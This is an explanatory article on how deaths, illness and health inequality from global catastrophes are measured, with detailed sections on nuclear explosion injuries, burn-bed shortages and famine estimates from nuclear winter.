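# Health consequences of global catastrophes: illness, death and unequal burdens

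## What counts as a global catastrophe, and how are its deaths and illnesses measured?

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms human well-being on a global scale. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, very large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Much of the harm from any of them would be to people's health, including burns, infection, hunger, untreated illness and early death. Epidemiologists have long had methods for counting such harm and comparing it between richer and poorer groups. But they developed these methods for ordinary years and smaller disasters, and applying them to a global catastrophe requires choices that can change the results substantially.

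### Definitions and thresholds

The definition of a global catastrophe goes back to Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), who conceded in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and illustrated it with two examples. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Later writers have tended to treat 10 million deaths as a threshold, which is a somewhat stronger reading than the text supports. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, call the figures relatively arbitrary but the most widely used in the field.

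For health purposes, the dollar figure is the weaker of the two measures. It counts property damage, so it gives more weight to places where property is expensive. A disaster could kill millions of people in poor countries while destroying property with a fairly low market value.

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that works on the governance of these risks, suggested a much higher threshold in 2016, the loss of at least 10% of the world's population. Its web page *Global Catastrophic Risks* now refers to a threat to "a large part of humanity, across multiple continents", without giving a number. Luke Kemp and colleagues raised the threshold to 25% in 2022 and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a category for events without historical precedent.

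A little over 60 million people die in the world each year, more than 43 million of them from non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer. At that rate, ten million deaths occur in about two months, while the deaths of ten per cent of humanity, some 830 million people, would take more than thirteen years.

The choice of threshold determines how many past events can be studied as global catastrophes. Many events meet a threshold of 10 million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list includes the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famines of British India, and COVID-19 also qualifies on most estimates of its true toll. Very few events meet a threshold of 10% of humanity. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, would have been 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani identify only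 the Black Death and the contested case of the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. They say the Black Death killed more than half the world's population, which matches the higher estimates for Europe alone, but it probably did kill a tenth of the world's population. Estimates for the largest catastrophes therefore have to come from models, while nearly all the direct evidence on who suffers most comes from events that a 10% threshold would exclude.

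An existential catastrophe is a global catastrophe so severe that it ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, judge that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, and know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be its primary cause. Either could still kill enormous numbers of people. Morbidity, which means illness, injury and disability as distinct from death, concerns survivors, so it arises mainly in catastrophes that are not existential.

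### The hazards

Researchers usually sort the hazards by whether people cause them. Supervolcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars are exogenous, or broadly unrelated to human activity. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced technologies are endogenous. Exogenous hazards are mostly rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, for example, cite a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will strike in the coming century.

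The risk from volcanoes is more contentious, partly because researchers define it differently. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a volcanic existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000, whereas the volcano researchers Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued that the chance of another eruption large enough to threaten civilisation is as high as 1 in 6. Both estimates could be roughly right because they are for different outcomes.

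The categories also overlap more than they appear to. An earthquake would happen without any human help, as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, but where and how people build strongly affects the damage. Famines once followed drought but now tend to follow war, market failure and social breakdown. Because income strongly affects where people live and what they can buy when food runs short, even a hazard that nobody caused is likely to harm people unequally. Hazards with different causes can also have similar effects. Asteroid impacts, very large eruptions and nuclear war would all put soot or aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so much of what researchers learn about famine after one of them applies to the others.

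The health literature treats advanced AI mostly as something that could worsen other hazards, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025) urges health professionals to investigate this danger. AI has no mortality model of its own. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health took its odds of AI-driven extinction by 2100 from a forecasting tournament, in which forecasters with strong records put the probability at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%.

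### The claim about health and inequality

Public health and the study of existential risk have had little to do with each other. In *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* (*BMJ Global Health*), Armitage (2026) argues that this is a missed opportunity, since both fields aim to protect the health of populations and to reduce health inequities, which are avoidable and unfair differences in health. Armitage describes existential hazards as improbable but severe, and says they could cause extensive illness and death worldwide and tend to amplify existing social and economic inequalities. Armitage adds that the hazards interact, so one failure can set off others in tightly connected natural and political systems.

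The claim about illness and death is easy to believe in outline but hard to quantify. The claim about inequality is harder to assess even in outline, because "amplify" has no definite meaning until someone picks a measure, and because economic inequality and health inequality need not rise or fall together. That claim also concerns places where few of the researchers work. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the field's publications and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

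### Counting deaths

Direct deaths come from the hazard itself, such as blast, infection or heat. Indirect deaths occur when the hazard disrupts food, water, medical care or public order, as when insulin stops arriving and a diabetic dies. For many kinds of catastrophe, according to Bostrom and Cirkovic, much of the damage comes from such second-order effects on society, and a count based on the causes written on death certificates will miss a large part of it.

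Excess mortality is the number of deaths observed in a period minus the number expected had the event not happened. It includes both direct and indirect deaths, and does not require anyone to determine the cause of each one. However, it depends on the expected number, or baseline, which nobody can observe.

Suppose a country with an ageing population recorded 100,000, 102,000, 104,000, 106,000 and 108,000 deaths in five successive years, and then 125,000 in the year of a disaster. Using the five-year average as the baseline gives 104,000 expected deaths and an excess of 21,000. Continuing the upward trend gives 110,000 expected deaths and an excess of 15,000. The excess is therefore 40% higher with the average than with the trend.

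Excess mortality is a net figure, so if people stay at home and fewer die on the roads, those avoided deaths offset some of the deaths the disaster caused. Some victims of a heatwave or an epidemic would have died within months anyway, so deaths later drop below the baseline for a while, and a count that stops at the peak will overstate the loss. Many poor countries also register deaths incompletely, so the number of observed deaths is itself an estimate there, and the uncertainty is often greatest where the toll may be worst.

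Deaths from future catastrophes are harder to measure, because both the number of deaths with the catastrophe and the baseline number without it come from a model. To project climate deaths in 2090, modellers have to assume how many people there will be, how old they will be, and how much they can spend on cooling and medical care. If they assume that poor countries grow rich, fewer people die in the baseline and probably fewer die of the heat too. Different assumptions can therefore produce quite different death tolls, even when two teams agree on the physics.

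Age also distorts comparisons. Two countries might each have 1 death a year per 1,000 people under 60 and 40 per 1,000 people over 60. If 10% of people are over 60 in one country and 30% in the other, their overall death rates are 4.9 and 12.7 per 1,000. The second rate is higher only because more people there are old. An age-standardised rate removes this effect by recalculating each country's rate as if both had the same mix of ages. If 20% of people were over 60 in each, both rates would be 8.8.

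Comparisons of risk should use age-standardised death rates, especially between rich and poor countries, because poor countries generally have younger populations. A disease that kills mainly old people can produce a low crude death rate in a poor country even when patients there fare worse than patients of the same age elsewhere. The crude rate is still the right one for working out how many graves or hospital beds a country needs.

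### Counting illness

Death counts leave out survivors, and they treat the death of a child and the death of a person of 90 as the same loss. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is the standard attempt to deal with both. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. It has two components, which the GBD 2019 Acute and Chronic Care Collaborators (2025), in *Characterising acute and chronic care needs*, report alongside the total:

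DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

To calculate years of life lost, analysts add up the years that each person who died could still have expected to live, using a reference table of life expectancy by age. If the table lists 80 more years for a five-year-old and 10 for an 80-year-old, the child's death counts eight times as much. A famine that kills young children and an epidemic that kills old people could therefore have the same death toll but very different totals in DALYs. To calculate years lived with disability, analysts multiply the time people spend with a condition by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). Someone who lives for 20 years with an injury weighted at 0.2 adds four DALYs.

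The Lancet Commission, which reported in October 2026, used DALYs to compare very different threats. Its broad definition of a threat covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, as described in the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. For each threat, the commission estimated the difference in expected DALYs between plausible best and worst scenarios from 2025 to 2100. Anderson reports that 17 threats each reached a billion DALYs or more. Obesity alone accounts for about 23 billion, compared with roughly 500 million for all of COVID-19.

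The obesity figure accumulates over 75 years, while the COVID-19 figure describes one event that has already happened, so comparing them doesn't show that obesity is a worse catastrophe than a pandemic. If "expected" has its usual statistical meaning, the commission's totals also weight harm by probability: an event with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100 billion DALYs would score one billion, the same as a certain loss of one billion. The commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off its list because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100, not because they would do little harm. Its ranking is useful for deciding where to spend money, but much less useful for understanding what a catastrophe would be like for the people in it.

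### Measuring inequality

Health inequality is a systematic difference in health between social groups or countries. Researchers express it as an absolute gap, by subtracting one group's rate from the other's, or as a ratio, by dividing one rate by the other. In a catastrophe, the two measures can lead to different conclusions about inequality.

In a hypothetical example, a better-off group has a baseline death rate of 5 per 1,000 a year and a worse-off group has a rate of 10, so the gap is 5 and the ratio is 2. The table shows how three invented catastrophes would affect these figures.

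| | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the catastrophe | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| It adds 5 to each rate | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| It doubles both rates | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| It adds 5 to one and 7 to the other | 10 | 17 | 7 | 1.7 |

If the catastrophe adds 5 to each rate, the gap stays at 5 but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. If it doubles both rates, the ratio stays at 2 but the gap doubles to 10. In the last row, the worse-off group suffers more additional deaths, so the gap widens even though the ratio falls. One author could therefore report, without error, that the disaster increased inequality, and another that it reduced it.

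If the baseline rates are *a* for the better-off group and *b* for the worse-off group, and the additional deaths per 1,000 are *x* and *y*, the gap widens whenever *y* is greater than *x*. The ratio rises only when *y*/*x* is greater than *b*/*a*, which here means that the worse-off group must suffer more than twice as many additional deaths per 1,000. Because the worse-off group starts with the higher rate, it always takes more additional deaths in that group to raise the ratio than to widen the gap. A finding that a disaster killed more poor people than rich people, per head, therefore shows a wider gap but does not by itself show a higher ratio. Reports of unequal tolls often give only that finding.

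### Four channels of unequal harm

Unequal harm can arise from differences in exposure to the hazard, susceptibility once exposed, access to care, and capacity to recover. People in crowded flats are more exposed to an epidemic, and people who are already malnourished are more susceptible to it. Those with no hospital in reach lack access to care, and a household without savings may still be hungry and ill years after a richer one has recovered.

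Research on climate and health includes similar lists. *Climate change, air pollution, and health inequality* (2026), an editorial on a collection of studies, lists exposures, biological susceptibility, social conditions and adaptive capacity as the factors that shape the harm.

The effects of exposure, susceptibility and access to care roughly multiply, so modest disadvantages in each can add up to a large one. If one group is 1.5 times as likely as another to be exposed, 1.5 times as likely to fall seriously ill once exposed, and 1.5 times as likely to die once ill, its death rate from the hazard will be about 3.4 times as high. These factors can also offset each other. A poor population may have worse hospitals but be less susceptible to a disease because it is younger. Capacity to recover affects health more slowly, so a study that ends when the emergency ends will miss most of its effect.

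There is little evidence on how much each channel contributes. *Climate Change and Emergency Medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found that studies consistently identified the same vulnerable populations, such as homeless people, rural communities and patients of under-resourced health systems. Few of the studies examined how structural inequities affect exposure, access to care or the capacity to adapt.

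## What injuries would nuclear explosions cause, and who could be treated?

A nuclear explosion injures people through blast, heat, a burst of radiation in the first minute and, if it happens near the ground, radioactive fallout over the following hours and days. Nearly all observations of these injuries in a city come from Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Both bombs exploded high in the air and left little fallout nearby, so estimates of what fallout would do to a city are based on weapons tests, physics and models.

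Researchers measure an explosion's size, or yield, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb about 21. Most strategic weapons today exceed 100 kilotons, according to *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a report from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament.

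### Blast, heat and radiation

FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, a manual for American emergency planners, uses a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level as its standard case. Within about 0.8 km, few buildings would remain standing and very few people would survive. Between 0.8 and 1.6 km, the blast would destroy most wooden houses and leave many people with injuries that need urgent treatment. Between 1.6 and 5 km, broken windows would cause most of the injuries. The pressure wave can rupture lungs and eardrums, but in a city, collapsing buildings and flying debris would injure many more people. Increasing the yield tenfold would only about double these distances.

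The heat arrives as a flash lasting a few seconds, which burns skin facing the fireball and starts fires that burn more people later. Heat weakens more slowly with distance than blast does, so burns become more important as yield increases. *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems* (Bell and Dallas, 2007) modelled ground-level explosions of 20 and 550 kilotons in New York, Chicago, Washington and Atlanta. In New York, about 287,000 people lived in the smaller weapon's blast zones and 141,000 in its burn zones. For the larger weapon, the figures were 2.6 million and 3.3 million. These figures are for residents, not casualties. Anyone without a direct view of the fireball would escape a flash burn, but the fires could still burn them. FEMA considers firestorms unlikely in modern American cities but acknowledges that they are poorly understood.

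Prompt radiation, which is released in the first minute, would cause casualties out to about 1.6 km from a 10-kiloton explosion. It matters most for small weapons, because with large ones, blast and heat would kill most of the people close enough to receive a lethal dose.

Fallout forms when an explosion near the ground draws up thousands of tons of dirt, which mixes with radioactive material and falls downwind. The most dangerous particles are about the size of sand or table salt and land within a few hours, mostly within tens of kilometres. They harm people mainly by giving off gamma rays from the ground and roofs. Fallout releases more than half of its energy in the first hour, so what people do on the first day largely determines their dose.

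### Radiation sickness and combined injuries

Doctors measure the absorbed dose of radiation in grays (Gy). A dose of about 1 Gy received within a few hours can cause acute radiation syndrome, which usually begins with nausea and vomiting. At several grays, radiation destroys so much bone marrow that the body cannot make enough white blood cells or platelets, and patients die of infection or bleeding weeks later. Above roughly 10 Gy, the lining of the gut also fails, and death usually follows within about two weeks. Above roughly 50 Gy, the circulation and the brain fail within days. These thresholds are approximate, and FEMA treats any dose above 8 Gy as lethal.

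The radiation dose that kills half the people who receive it depends on their medical care. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), a Japanese-American institute, has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings for decades. RERF's *Acute Death Due to Radiation* puts this dose at 2.9 to 3.3 Gy to the bone marrow, based on records of about 7,600 people who were inside Japanese houses in Hiroshima. A UN scientific committee added evidence from accidents and radiotherapy and estimated 2.5 Gy with little or no care and at least 5 Gy with extensive care.

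Treatment for radiation sickness would make the most difference to people with doses between about 2.5 and 5 Gy. After an explosion like Hiroshima's, few people would fall in that range. The dose there halved with every 200 metres from the explosion, according to RERF's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program*, so people with equal shielding would have received between 2.5 and 5 Gy only in a ring about 200 metres wide. Doses from fallout would decline much more gradually with distance, so fallout from a ground-level explosion could leave far more people in that range.

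Burns and wounds make radiation sickness more dangerous. Broken skin lets in bacteria while damaged bone marrow leaves the body less able to fight them, and FEMA warns that patients with combined injuries do worse than patients with either injury alone. Such patients would be common. Among survivors in Japan, 70% had blast injuries, 65% had burns and 20% had radiation injuries, according to *Nuclear bomb and public health*, a medical review. At least 35% must therefore have had both blast injuries and burns. How much the combination raises the death rate in people must mostly be inferred, because RERF could not separate deaths in the first few weeks into those from radiation, burns and other injuries. Hiroshima Committee's *Hiroshima & Nagasaki Bombing*, a campaign page, attributes 60% of the Hiroshima deaths to burns and 20% each to blast and radiation, but these shares can only be rough.

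### What happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Death rates fell steeply with distance from the explosion. The City of Hiroshima estimates that about half of the people within 1,200 metres died on the same day. RERF reports estimates, based on early interviews with survivors, that half of people survived at 1,000 to 1,200 metres in Hiroshima and at 1,000 to 1,300 metres in Nagasaki.

In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein gives a much higher death rate for children, with around 98% of schoolchildren dying about 1 km from the Hiroshima explosion. The interviews probably understate the death rate, since nobody could interview a family with no survivors. Many older schoolchildren were also outdoors that morning clearing firebreaks, unshielded from the flash.

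Wellerstein shows that estimates of the total deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki cluster around a low and a high figure for each city. In the 1940s, the US military estimated about 70,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In the 1970s, Japanese and international scientists estimated about 140,000 and 70,000. RERF estimates that 90,000 to 166,000 people died in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months.

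The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how many people were in the two cities. The bombs destroyed military records and killed entire families, and the early estimates omitted many commuters and Korean forced labourers. The lower total therefore undercounts some of the people who had the least choice about being there. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two totals and recommends that writers state whose total they use.

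A bomb's yield alone is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Nagasaki's bomb was more powerful than Hiroshima's but killed about half as many people on either set of estimates. This was partly because Hiroshima stood on a flat river delta, while ridges shielded parts of Nagasaki, as UCLA's *Children of the Atomic Bomb* explains.

The Hiroshima bomb also destroyed most of the city's medical services. *Nuclear Disarmament*, a page from the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, lists 90% of doctors and 88% of nurses as dead and 80% of hospitals as destroyed. It gives no source, and the staff percentages probably include the injured. But most doctors and nurses were almost certainly unable to work when they were needed most.

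### What models estimate for a modern city or war

The table compares estimates for attacks of very different sizes. The US Office of Technology Assessment produced the Detroit figures in 1979 for an evening attack without warning, in which a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) weapon explodes in the air. *Nuclear war between Israel and Iran* models attacks on Tehran with several weapons at once. The totals for the two wars come from other work quoted in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), an editorial that many medical journals published together.

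| Attack | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit, one megaton | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| Tehran, several 100-kiloton weapons | 44% of residents | About 20% of residents |
| Tehran, several 500-kiloton weapons | 86% of residents | About 10% of residents |
| A war with 250 weapons | 120 million | Not given |
| A US-Russia war | 200 million or more | Not given |

The Tehran figures show that a heavier attack can leave fewer people to treat, because it kills people whom smaller weapons would have injured. The number of patients is therefore a poor measure of an attack's severity.

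The choice of targets affects the totals at least as much as the number of weapons. In Bell and Dallas's simulations, the same 550-kiloton weapon put seven times as many people in the burn zones in New York as in Atlanta. Abbasi and colleagues' figure for the smaller war is equivalent to 480,000 deaths per weapon. If a US-Russia war involved 1,000 weapons, 200 million deaths would be 200,000 per weapon, and a full exchange could involve more weapons than that. Many of them would probably be aimed at missile silos, bases and other military sites, some of them remote, and several might hit the same target. An attack on silos would still endanger people far from any city, because weapons that explode near the ground to destroy hardened targets produce the most local fallout. The editorial gives no breakdown by target, so its totals are best read as results for particular war plans, not forecasts.

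Fallout is the least certain part of the models for single cities. Bell and Dallas modeled a 20-kiloton explosion in New York and estimated that 1.6 million people would be in areas where fallout would kill at least 0.5% of the population, more than five times the number in the blast zones. However, they chose days when the wind would carry fallout over hospitals. They also wrote that buildings typically provide 10% to 80% protection, whereas FEMA expects a basement or the middle of a large building to reduce the dose by at least 90%.

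Some of this disagreement concerns radioactive dust getting indoors. FEMA has the better evidence on that point, since data from weapons tests suggest that breathing in or swallowing fallout contributes less than 10% of the dose to people outside. But Bell and Dallas also expected many people to flee by car and get stuck in traffic with almost no protection, and good shelter would not help people who left it too early.

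More authoritative estimates may come soon. Health Policy Watch's *WHO gets mandate to update its work on health impacts* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) will update its last assessment, which is more than 30 years old. A UN scientific panel will publish its own report in 2027. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the main recent American review, did not cover radiation's effects on people.

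### Burn patients and burn beds

Severe burns need weeks of intensive treatment, and even rich countries have few burn beds. Bell and Dallas put the US total at roughly 1,500, most of them already in use. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce* (2017) counts 1,835 beds in 128 burn centres.

Estimates of the number of burn patients vary widely. Bell and Dallas cite a planning assumption that about 15% of people in the flash-burn zones would suffer burns. Applying it to their second- and third-degree zones for a 20-kiloton weapon gives about 2,000 patients in Washington and 6,500 in New York. This calculation excludes people closer to the explosion, where fires would injure almost everyone. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce* suggests 15,000 patients with burns deeper than superficial for the same yield. *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* (2026)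 quotes a 2009 National Academies estimate that a 10-kiloton explosion in a large US city would require 42,000 burn beds.

These figures differ by a factor of about 20, probably because they make different assumptions about how many people would be outdoors and how far fires would spread. Even the lowest exceeds the national supply of burn beds, although some second-degree burns would not need one. In the 2009 figures, there were 1,333 burn beds, enough for about 3% of the patients who would need one. Intensive care would be less scarce, with 61,000 beds for 134,000 patients, but those beds are spread across the country.

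Many of the nearest hospitals would be unable to operate. In Bell and Dallas's 550-kiloton simulations, each of the four cities lost at least half of the hospital beds in the affected area and the 20 miles around it. FEMA tells local planners to assume that no significant federal help will be on the scene for the first 24 to 72 hours. Some surviving staff would also be unsure how to handle contaminated patients. In *Readiness for Radiological and Nuclear Events among Emergency Medical Personnel*, 37.3% of those surveyed did not know what protective equipment to use.

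Speakers at the Pugwash workshop concluded that no realistic health-care response exists for a nuclear explosion in a populated area. That seems right for severe burns, but it is too sweeping for other injuries. After a single explosion, hospitals on the edge of the city could still save people with fractures, deep cuts, smaller burns or moderate radiation doses, if those people could reach them. After a war that hit dozens of cities, few patients could count on help from elsewhere.

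### Who would be hit hardest

If cities were targeted, their residents would be the most exposed to blast and heat. There is little direct evidence on how injuries would differ by income within a city, so most of what follows is inferred from how the injuries occur. People who work outdoors, such as builders and street vendors, would be more likely to be directly exposed to the fireball's light and heat.

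Housing would matter most for fallout. Suppose a person in the open would receive 10 Gy over the first day. Someone in a flimsy building that halves the dose would receive 5 Gy, which would probably be fatal without treatment. Someone in a basement that cuts the dose to a tenth would receive 1 Gy and would very probably survive. In the middle of a large concrete building, where FEMA's protection factors reach 200, the dose could be as low as 0.05 Gy.

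Richer people would not always be better protected from radiation. A tenant in the middle of a concrete apartment block would be better protected than the owner of a wooden suburban house without a basement. Training slides from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory (LLNL) note that many American homes lack adequate protection. But residents of informal settlements would generally be poorly protected, because thin sheet metal and wood stop little radiation and solid buildings may be too far away.

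Not having a car could protect people in the first hours by keeping them indoors while the fallout was strongest, but it would be a serious disadvantage when fires approached or officials ordered an evacuation. Prisoners and patients in hospitals and nursing homes could not leave without help from staff, who might be injured or absent. Bell and Dallas also expected multiple injuries to be especially dangerous for the old, the young and the infirm.

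Countries with fewer hospitals could treat fewer of the injured, as *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* argues about that region. The difference in survival would probably be small for people with the worst burns. If a rich country could treat 3% of them and a poor country none, nearly all would die in both. The difference would be larger for people who needed only fluids, antibiotics or basic surgery.

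Which countries suffered most would depend first on where the weapons fell. A US-Russia war would cause most of its direct deaths in fairly rich countries, and an India-Pakistan war in much poorer ones.

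## How many people could starve if smoke or ash blocked the sun?

A nuclear war could kill more people through hunger than through blast, heat and radiation, including people in countries far from any explosion. If enough soot from burning cities rose above the rain clouds, it would spread around the world and dim the sun for years. Crops would then fail in the cold, dark and dry conditions that scientists call nuclear winter. A very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could have a similar effect.

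The most widely quoted estimates come from Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues. In 2022 they calculated that a nuclear war would leave between 255 million and 5.3 billion people without food by the end of the second year. The two figures are for the smallest and largest of six hypothetical wars, so the range mainly reflects the size of the war. The estimate for each war is also very uncertain.

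### From burning cities to lost harvests

A nuclear explosion starts many fires at once. Where there is enough to burn, they can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air draws in wind from every side and carries smoke upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 17 km up depending on latitude, has almost no rain. Soot that reaches the stratosphere absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further.

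Researchers measure this soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss*, estimate that an injection of 5 Tg would fall to 37% of its initial mass in 8.7 years (its e-folding time). About 80% would remain after two years.

Xia's team fed simulated weather from a climate model, for injections of 5 to 150 Tg of soot, into a crop model and a fishery model. The air over farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C with 5 Tg and up to 14.8°C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the whole planet was only about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age, although that average includes the oceans, which cool less than land. Temperatures were lowest one to two years after the war and stayed below normal for more than ten years. Rainfall also decreased, especially in the monsoon regions.

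Crops grow more slowly in the cold, so they may not ripen before the season ends. In the 5 Tg case, the calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans fell by 7% on average over the first five years. In the 47 Tg case they fell by up to 50%, and in the 150 Tg case by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Even a 7% loss would be larger than any global shortfall since UN records began in 1961. Fish catches fell less than harvests, but fish supply too few calories to make up the difference.

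Other crop models give broadly similar results. In the 5 Tg case, six of them projected larger food losses on average than the one Xia's team used. In a Penn State University model, global maize yields fell by up to 80% after a large war, Firstpost reported. However, nobody has calibrated a crop model for the light conditions of a nuclear winter. Researchers have begun growing plants under such conditions in test chambers but have not finished, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026).

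### Turning lost harvests into deaths

The table gives the results for the six wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and in the sixth, weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
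| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The number of people without food is 9 to 18 times the number of direct deaths. To calculate it, Xia and colleagues assumed that stored food runs out in the first year and that all international food trade stops. They also assumed that people eat half of the grain that livestock would have eaten, and that households keep wasting food at the usual rate, about a fifth on average. In their calculation, each country gives 1,911 kcal a day, enough for an underweight person to stay active, to as many of its residents as it can, and everyone else gets no food and starves.

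Suppose a country of 100 million people has 2,800 kcal per person per day, and failed harvests reduce this to 1,120, or 112 billion kcal in total. At a survival intake of 1,911 kcal each, that would feed about 59 million people and leave 41 million without food. If everyone got an equal share instead, all 100 million would fall far below that intake, and most would eventually starve if the shortage lasted. These figures assume that nobody wastes food. If households wasted a fifth, the rest would feed only 47 million.

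The rule therefore gives the lowest number of deaths that the food supply allows in a severe shortage, but it may overestimate deaths in a mild one. With 1,700 kcal per person, the rule would leave 11 million people without food, whereas equal rations would leave everyone thin and less active but probably keep most of them alive. Real countries would not share food in either of these ways, and who died would depend on age, sex and income, among other things.

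The number of people without food is also not a measure of excess mortality. Xia's team calculated that stopping trade in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, would have left 5.2% of people, or about 350 million, without enough domestic food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg war, because in the war scenario people eat half of the livestock's grain. The smallest estimate in the table therefore mostly reflects countries' dependence on imports. In the larger wars, lost harvests account for most of the total.

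The last two columns also should not be added together, because the food calculation still includes the people the weapons killed, up to 360 million in the largest war.

Xia and colleagues left out some problems that would raise the toll. They assumed that farmers would have as much fuel, fertiliser and irrigation water as they needed, and their crop model did not include killing frosts or damage from the ultraviolet light that a thinner ozone layer would let through. They also left out responses that would lower the toll, such as switching to hardier crops, planting new land and producing food without sunlight. Each case above 5 Tg uses a single run of one climate model.

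### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

All of these estimates start with the soot already high in the atmosphere, and whether it would get there is the most disputed step. The modern case that it would comes from *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), in which Robock, Toon and colleagues considered a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs. They argued that modern cities contain a lot of fuel, and that strong subtropical sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it to heights where little removes it.

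Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) and found no nuclear winter. When they placed 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 km up, they got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. But when they simulated the fires, these produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, most of which stayed below about 12 km, where weather would soon remove it. In that case, significant effects on global temperature were small and ended within five years.

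The two groups therefore differ mainly over how much soot the fires would produce and what kind of fires they would be, as Hess concluded in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020). Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, tested the first question in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). When the simulated fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When 100 simultaneous fires burned 160 kg per square metre, with the characteristics of historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

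Both sides use wildfires as evidence. Xia and colleagues point out that smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, and stayed there for months. Reisner's team cites large forest fires as evidence against significant cooling. The wildfires confirm that sunlight can lift smoke that is already high up. But they burned trees rather than cities, and they put at most 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table.

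University and civilian government scientists have mostly found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned this, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike self-destructive. That interest is a reason to check the Los Alamos result independently, though it isn't evidence about how much fuel a city contains. Jehn reports that outside researchers cannot easily get the data and code for such checks. The Livermore study doesn't fit the pattern well, since it found cooling when there was enough fuel to burn.

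Congress asked the National Academies to review the question. Their committee traced the chain from the use of weapons to the effects on society and listed what is uncertain at each step, but ran no models of its own. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Scientists are still unsure, for example, how rubble burns and whether past city fires are a good guide to fires in modern cities, which have different building materials. The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

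Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) have already done one such check of the climate step. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, they used a British climate model to simulate a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. With 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by 5°C and the United States by 4°C. The effects lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. But this simulation also started with the soot already in the stratosphere, so it doesn't help settle the dispute about fires.

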